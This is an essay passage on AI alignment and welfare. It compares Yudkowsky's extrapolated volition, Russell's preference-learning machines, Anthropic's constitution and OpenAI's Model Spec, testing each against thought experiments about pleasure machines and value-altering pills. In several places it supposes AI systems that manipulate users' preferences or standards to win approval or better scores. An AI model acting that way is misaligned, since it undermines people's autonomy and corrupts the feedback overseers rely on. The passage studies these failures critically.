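Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B follows the request he would have made if he had known. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it would need more agreement to act than to hold back.

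Under this proposal, the AI probably wouldn't give Arneson the pill. His love for Sam doesn't rest on a factual mistake, such as a wrong belief about where a diamond is, so learning more wouldn't remove it. The case of the man who willingly uses the machine is harder, because full information about an intense pleasure may include what it is like to feel it. If the AI gives its imagined version of the man that experience, it may change him as it would a real person, and his "informed" wish would then be a product of the treatment. If the AI leaves the experience out, the imagined man chooses without knowing what the pleasure feels like.

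*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a general version of this point about "laundered" preferences, which theorists have corrected for bias and ignorance. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions, such as addiction, disqualify a choice, and they can't get those standards from the preferences themselves.

The result also depends on when the extrapolation starts. If it starts from people alive today, humanity's wishes would probably rule out Huxley's hatchery. But if Mustapha Mond switched on the same AI, it would start from people the hatchery had made, and it might keep the hatchery open. The AI could also start Jeremy's fantasies immediately, without asking first, if nearly everyone would welcome them after enough thought.

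In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper about Bob and the recommender, proposed machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. They begin uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. This uncertainty should make a machine defer to people, because a person who reaches for the off switch gives it evidence that it has made a mistake. Your refusals would likewise be strong evidence against Jeremy's fantasies.

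The verdict on the pill is less clear, because it depends on whether the machine serves the preferences Arneson has now or the ones he could have. Carroll and colleagues cite Russell's own warning that a system built simply to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make them easier to satisfy. Behaviour is also a poor guide in the two cases where people have no complaints. An Epsilon who asks for soma every evening gives the machine no sign that anything is wrong, and B-19's 1,500 presses would look like an overwhelming preference.

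### Roles, flourishing and guided change

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that designers should aim at preferences at all, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change with context. They propose aligning each system with the norms of its social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and having everyone with a stake negotiate those norms.

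A human assistant who slipped his employer a pill would be a bad assistant, however happy the employer became. The assistant's role therefore seems to rule out both Arneson's pill and Jeremy's fantasies without any theory of welfare. The role gives less guidance when the user is willing. The owner of an amusement arcade could give such a user the pleasure he wants, but a doctor perhaps could not, and there is no agreement yet on the role of a machine that supplies pleasure for life. In Huxley's society, any agreement on that role would be suspect, because the hatchery has shaped almost everyone who would take part in making it.

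Other researchers want AI to aim at good lives directly. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) complain that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, as psychology once concentrated on illness. They want systems that also support flourishing, and they cite research in which flourishing includes health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. That resembles an objective list, but they insist that flourishing be "user-authored". They distinguish *consented guidance*, in which a user authorises a system to bring her actions into line with her higher-order goals, from *technocratic imposition*, in which somebody else sets those goals for her.

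The hatchery, the unwanted pill and Jeremy's fantasies are all plainly technocratic imposition. In the willing user's case, however, two of the group's commitments conflict. The group accepts that some people will want a system that simply follows instructions, and this user has given his instructions. But the group also wants people to keep the capacity to decide what the system pursues, and a man who has forgotten that he is in a machine no longer has that capacity.

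Kanwal and Tran also require that a person's preferences develop coherently and with protection from manipulation. Their conditions would presumably allow Diana's exercise but not Bob's conversion. The willing user endorses what happens to him, but once the machine has wiped his memory, he is badly misinformed about his own life. Arneson is better informed after taking the pill, since he learns more science every day. If the pill fails this condition, it is because his new values didn't grow out of his old ones, so the verdict depends heavily on what "coherent" means.

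### Two companies' documents

Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude using a published description of the character it wants Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Claude should not flatter people or encourage reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it. If a user depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the user having other people to turn to.

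Anthropic hopes that Claude will be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people go back to for the good it does them and not out of compulsion. To avoid imposing one idea of the good life, it refers Claude to humanity's accumulated wisdom, according to which isolation and manipulation are corrosive, moralising is disrespectful, and honesty and support for a person's growth show real care. These judgements could come from an objective list theory of welfare. But Anthropic also wants people to leave a conversation "feeling better off", which is much closer to hedonism. It also wants them to make their own decisions about their lives. These aims can conflict when a user willingly accepts AI-administered pleasure, and Claude then has to use judgement to weigh them.

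OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage relevant to approved pleasure, in which OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and equally against one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

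The proposals disagree most sharply about whether an AI may act on a prediction of what people would want after reflection. Yudkowsky's AI does, whereas OpenAI's should help people reflect and then wait for their answer. OpenAI's AI could not start Jeremy's fantasies even if it knew for certain that someone would come to want them. If a user is willing to use the machine, the AI should apparently warn him and then provide it.

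OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using the company's models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, and thezvi reports that the new version keeps these limits. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also says it prefers AI that many people can "help shape" to AI controlled by a few. Together, these positions rule out building a hatchery for Mond to produce a society of contented people. They don't settle what a model should do when an Epsilon who already exists asks for soma, though faithfulness to his intent suggests giving it to him.

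The table shows the most natural reading of each proposal. Most of the verdicts are inferences from general principles, and both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

| Proposal | Willing user of the machine | Arneson's pill | Contented society | Pleasure given unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | No verdict without a definition of full information | Probably refuses | Depends on whether it starts from people today or from the citizens | Could give it, if extrapolated wishes agree |
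| Russell's preference-learning machines | Lets him in | Depends on whether present or future preferences count | Serves the citizens; no verdict on creating them | Refuses |
| Role-based norms | No verdict until people agree on the role | Refuses | No verdict, since the hatchery shaped the negotiators | Refuses |
| Positive alignment | No clear verdict | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Constructive alignment | Probably refuses | Probably refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
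| Anthropic's constitution | No fixed verdict; Claude weighs his autonomy against his flourishing | Refuses | Probably refuses | Refuses |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Warns him, then lets him in | Refuses | Refuses to build it; no clear verdict on serving it | Refuses |

The proposals mostly agree about Arneson and Jeremy's victim, who have both said no, but they disagree about a man who says yes and about people who came into existence too late to refuse.

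### Choices that somebody makes anyway

An AI's designers cannot avoid answering at least four of the disputed questions, because whatever the system does amounts to an answer to each.

Written aims have to settle whose preferences count, and at which time. Suppose Alice tells OpenAI's model not to let her order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. By thezvi's account, the model should remind her of the rule and order the cake if she still wants it, because later instructions override earlier ones from the same person. Alice therefore couldn't use the model to bind herself to healthy food. That is defensible, since she may have had good reasons to change her mind, but thezvi would let people bind themselves more firmly, at least by making the rule a nuisance to undo. Whatever an assistant does with her request favors either her earlier preference or her later one.

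Written aims also have to settle *whether created preferences count*. Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that an AI can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to induce. A developer who ignores the question in effect counts those wants in full, because a satisfied want looks the same in the data wherever it came from.

Designers also have to choose *a baseline for influence*, such as Bob's life without the recommender. Ruan says that anyone who measures flourishing has to state this baseline, as well as whose flourishing it is, over what period, and who has the authority to decide. Companies commonly compare a new version of a product with the previous one. If the previous version had already made people dependent, a new version that weaned them off the product would show up as a loss of users.

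Finally, written aims have to settle *whether anything counts apart from people's attitudes*. For example, they have to settle whether a contented user's lack of friends is a problem the system should take into account. His ratings can't reflect that lack unless he minds it.

Carroll and colleagues show how training settles the first of these questions by default. The usual objective adds up rewards over time without specifying which version of the person does the scoring, so that depends on when developers collect the scores. Clicks reflect a person's standards at the time of clicking, as with Bob's recommender. If developers instead record someone's preferences first and then train the system on that fixed record, it serves the standards the person held at the start. In one example, a therapy chatbot is trained this way for a man called Charlie. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought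 when developers recorded his preferences, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would soon have begun to question them. Two companies could therefore publish the same sentence about wellbeing but treat Charlie in opposite ways because they collected their scores at different times.

Companies now train models on the written documents too, so a clear sentence can compete with the ratings. But Edelman and colleagues object that values written as plain text, with no account of what a value is, depend on a language model's own interpretation. When a sentence uses a vague phrase like a person's "genuine interest", the model's idea of what that means comes partly from the rest of its training, including the ratings that the sentence was supposed to correct.

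The new Model Spec shows how much a specific written rule can matter. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, because people differ and their feedback and context show what they prefer. But it kept a firmer rule about objectivity. Users can ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Feedback is a reasonable way to learn that somebody likes short answers, but a bad way to learn that she likes hearing that she is right. Without the written exception, the model would have no rule for treating these two preferences differently.

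### Choices that can wait

Designers can let the willing user into the tank as long as they believe that an informed adult may make that choice. They don't have to settle whether hedonism is true, how much pleasure makes up for a lost friendship, or whether life in the tank is worse for him than a real one. Most requests to a chatbot, such as fixing a spreadsheet, raise none of these questions.

A rule against *produced approval* also doesn't require a full theory of welfare. It would forbid an AI to win people's approval by changing the standards they judge by. Hedonists could accept the rule because such approval is weak evidence of pleasure. Defenders of preference-affecting views don't count satisfying wants created this way as a benefit, and list theorists don't measure a good life by approval. Hedonists would give up the most, since the rule excludes some treatments that people would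 enjoy.

Anthropic's document relies mostly on judgement, but a firm rule could still fit in it. Askell and colleagues allow that rules make most sense where errors would do serious harm, where judgement may not be robust, or where the lack of a firm commitment invites manipulation. A system that can produce the approval people use to judge it seems to meet all three conditions. They also warn that training a model on a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help, may teach it that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. The rule would therefore need careful wording, since a model trained never to alter anyone's tastes might learn never to recommend a difficult book.

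### Telling manipulation from teaching

The rule has to allow teaching and therapy, which also change people's standards. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies deliberately shape some preferences, through moral education and campaigns against smoking, and that most people regard this as help. Writers on AI have suggested several tests to distinguish such help from manipulation.

*Endorsement on reflection* is the most common. It is Anthropic's test for reliance, and Edelman and colleagues use it to distinguish a real change of values from drift caused by outside pressure. It works well for the Claude users who sent a message Claude had drafted and then said it wasn't them. But an AI can pass the test by changing the person who does the reflecting, as Arneson's pill does. It could also guide the reflection by choosing which considerations to raise and in what order. Even without interference,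 people tend to value an option more after they have chosen it, according to research that Kanwal and Tran review, so asking afterwards makes the test too easy to pass. Asking beforehand avoids this but makes the test too strict. A man with severe depression may be unable to believe that he will ever enjoy anything again, and so would not endorse caring about his old hobbies.

The *disclosure* test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. OpenAI applies something similar when its model helps a user compare job offers. According to Infobae, the model may assume that she still cares about predictable hours, which she once mentioned, as long as it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. Disclosure is effective against influence that depends on concealment, such as a lie about a booking, but not against influence that works even when the person knows about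 it. Arneson could read a complete account of the pill's chemistry, and the pill would still erase his love for Sam. The investors who noticed that an AI was personalising its arguments still moved towards its ranking. Disclosure can also fail to inform people if a company puts it in a document that nobody finishes.

*Reversibility* means that the person can go back. This is valuable when people still want to, and a developer can make it more than a formality by building in a return, as with Nozick's first machine, which brought its users out every two years. But a second pill that would restore Arneson's old attachments doesn't help him, because after the first he doesn't want to take it. An AI that gave it to him automatically would be overriding a calm and rational man, unless he had agreed to this in advance.

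Even used together, the three tests don't rank learning to read above taking Arneson's pill, which is a strange result. A child who learns to read could not have endorsed the change beforehand, endorses it afterwards, and would learn just as well if her teacher explained what was happening. The same is true of Arneson and his pill. The two cases differ only in reversibility, where the pill does better because nobody can unlearn how to read.

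Reading seems to differ from the pill because it gives the child more ways to form and revise her own opinions, including a low opinion of her teacher, while the pill fixes in advance what Arneson will care about. Kanwal and Tran's demand that changes be empowering is similar. But that demand depends on the ability to think for oneself being valuable whether or not people want it, which is one item from an objective list. So the rule against produced approval doesn't need most of a theory of welfare, but it probably needs this part.

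Developers could avoid part of this difficulty by restricting what they reward instead of what the AI may do. An AI tutor could still change its pupils' tastes, but the developer wouldn't reward it for approval that depended on the change. The developer would reward it for giving pupils what they had wanted beforehand, or for what independent examiners found the pupils could now do. Nobody would have to classify each lesson as teaching or manipulation. The developer would still need to detect when pupils' standards had changed, which was hard even in the simple case of Jonathan and his phone. And an AI that wasn't rewarded for manipulating people might still do it by accident.

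### Spreading weight over several theories

A designer who can't decide between theories of welfare could weight each one by how likely she thinks it is to be true. Suppose she gives hedonism 40%, a preference-affecting view 35% and an objective-list theory 25%. Suppose also that giving him Arneson's pill, compared with refusing, scores +50 on the first, −60 on the second and −20 on the third. The weighted total is 0.4 × 50 − 0.35 × 60 − 0.25 × 20 = −6, so the AI should not give him the pill.

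This is attractive because every theory counts toward the result, but it offers little protection against intense pleasure. If a chemist doubles the pleasure, the pill's hedonism score becomes +100 and its total becomes +14. The designer could cut hedonism's weight to 5% and give the other theories 60% and 35%. The losses would then come to 0.6 × 60 + 0.35 × 20 = 43, and any pill that scored more than 860 on hedonism would outweigh them. A theory that sets no limit on how good pleasure can be will dominate the calculation once the pleasure is intense enough, however unlikely the designer thinks the theory is.

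The sum also assumes that a point means the same thing in every theory. Nobody knows how to compare a unit of pleasure with a unit of friendship across theories that disagree about whether friendship matters. If the designer had measured pleasure in units half the size, the original pill would have scored +100 instead of +50, which would have changed the verdict without any change to the pill.

Voting removes both problems. With the first set of weights, 60% of the vote goes against the pill at any dose. But voting doesn't account for how much is at stake, so a painkiller that scored +1,000 on hedonism and −1 on the other two theories would lose by the same margin. Nick Bostrom has suggested imagining the theories as delegates in a parliament who can bargain, so that the hedonists might give up Arneson's pill in return for support on the painkiller. That seems more sensible, although the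 outcome depends on which decisions the parliament considers and on the rules for bargaining. Constraints fit badly into any of these schemes, because someone who thinks that Arneson's refusal is final doesn't regard it as a large negative score.

The designer also has to choose the weights. She could let the public choose them and have the AI update them as opinion changes, but an AI that scored better when people believed in hedonism would then have a reason to persuade them of it.
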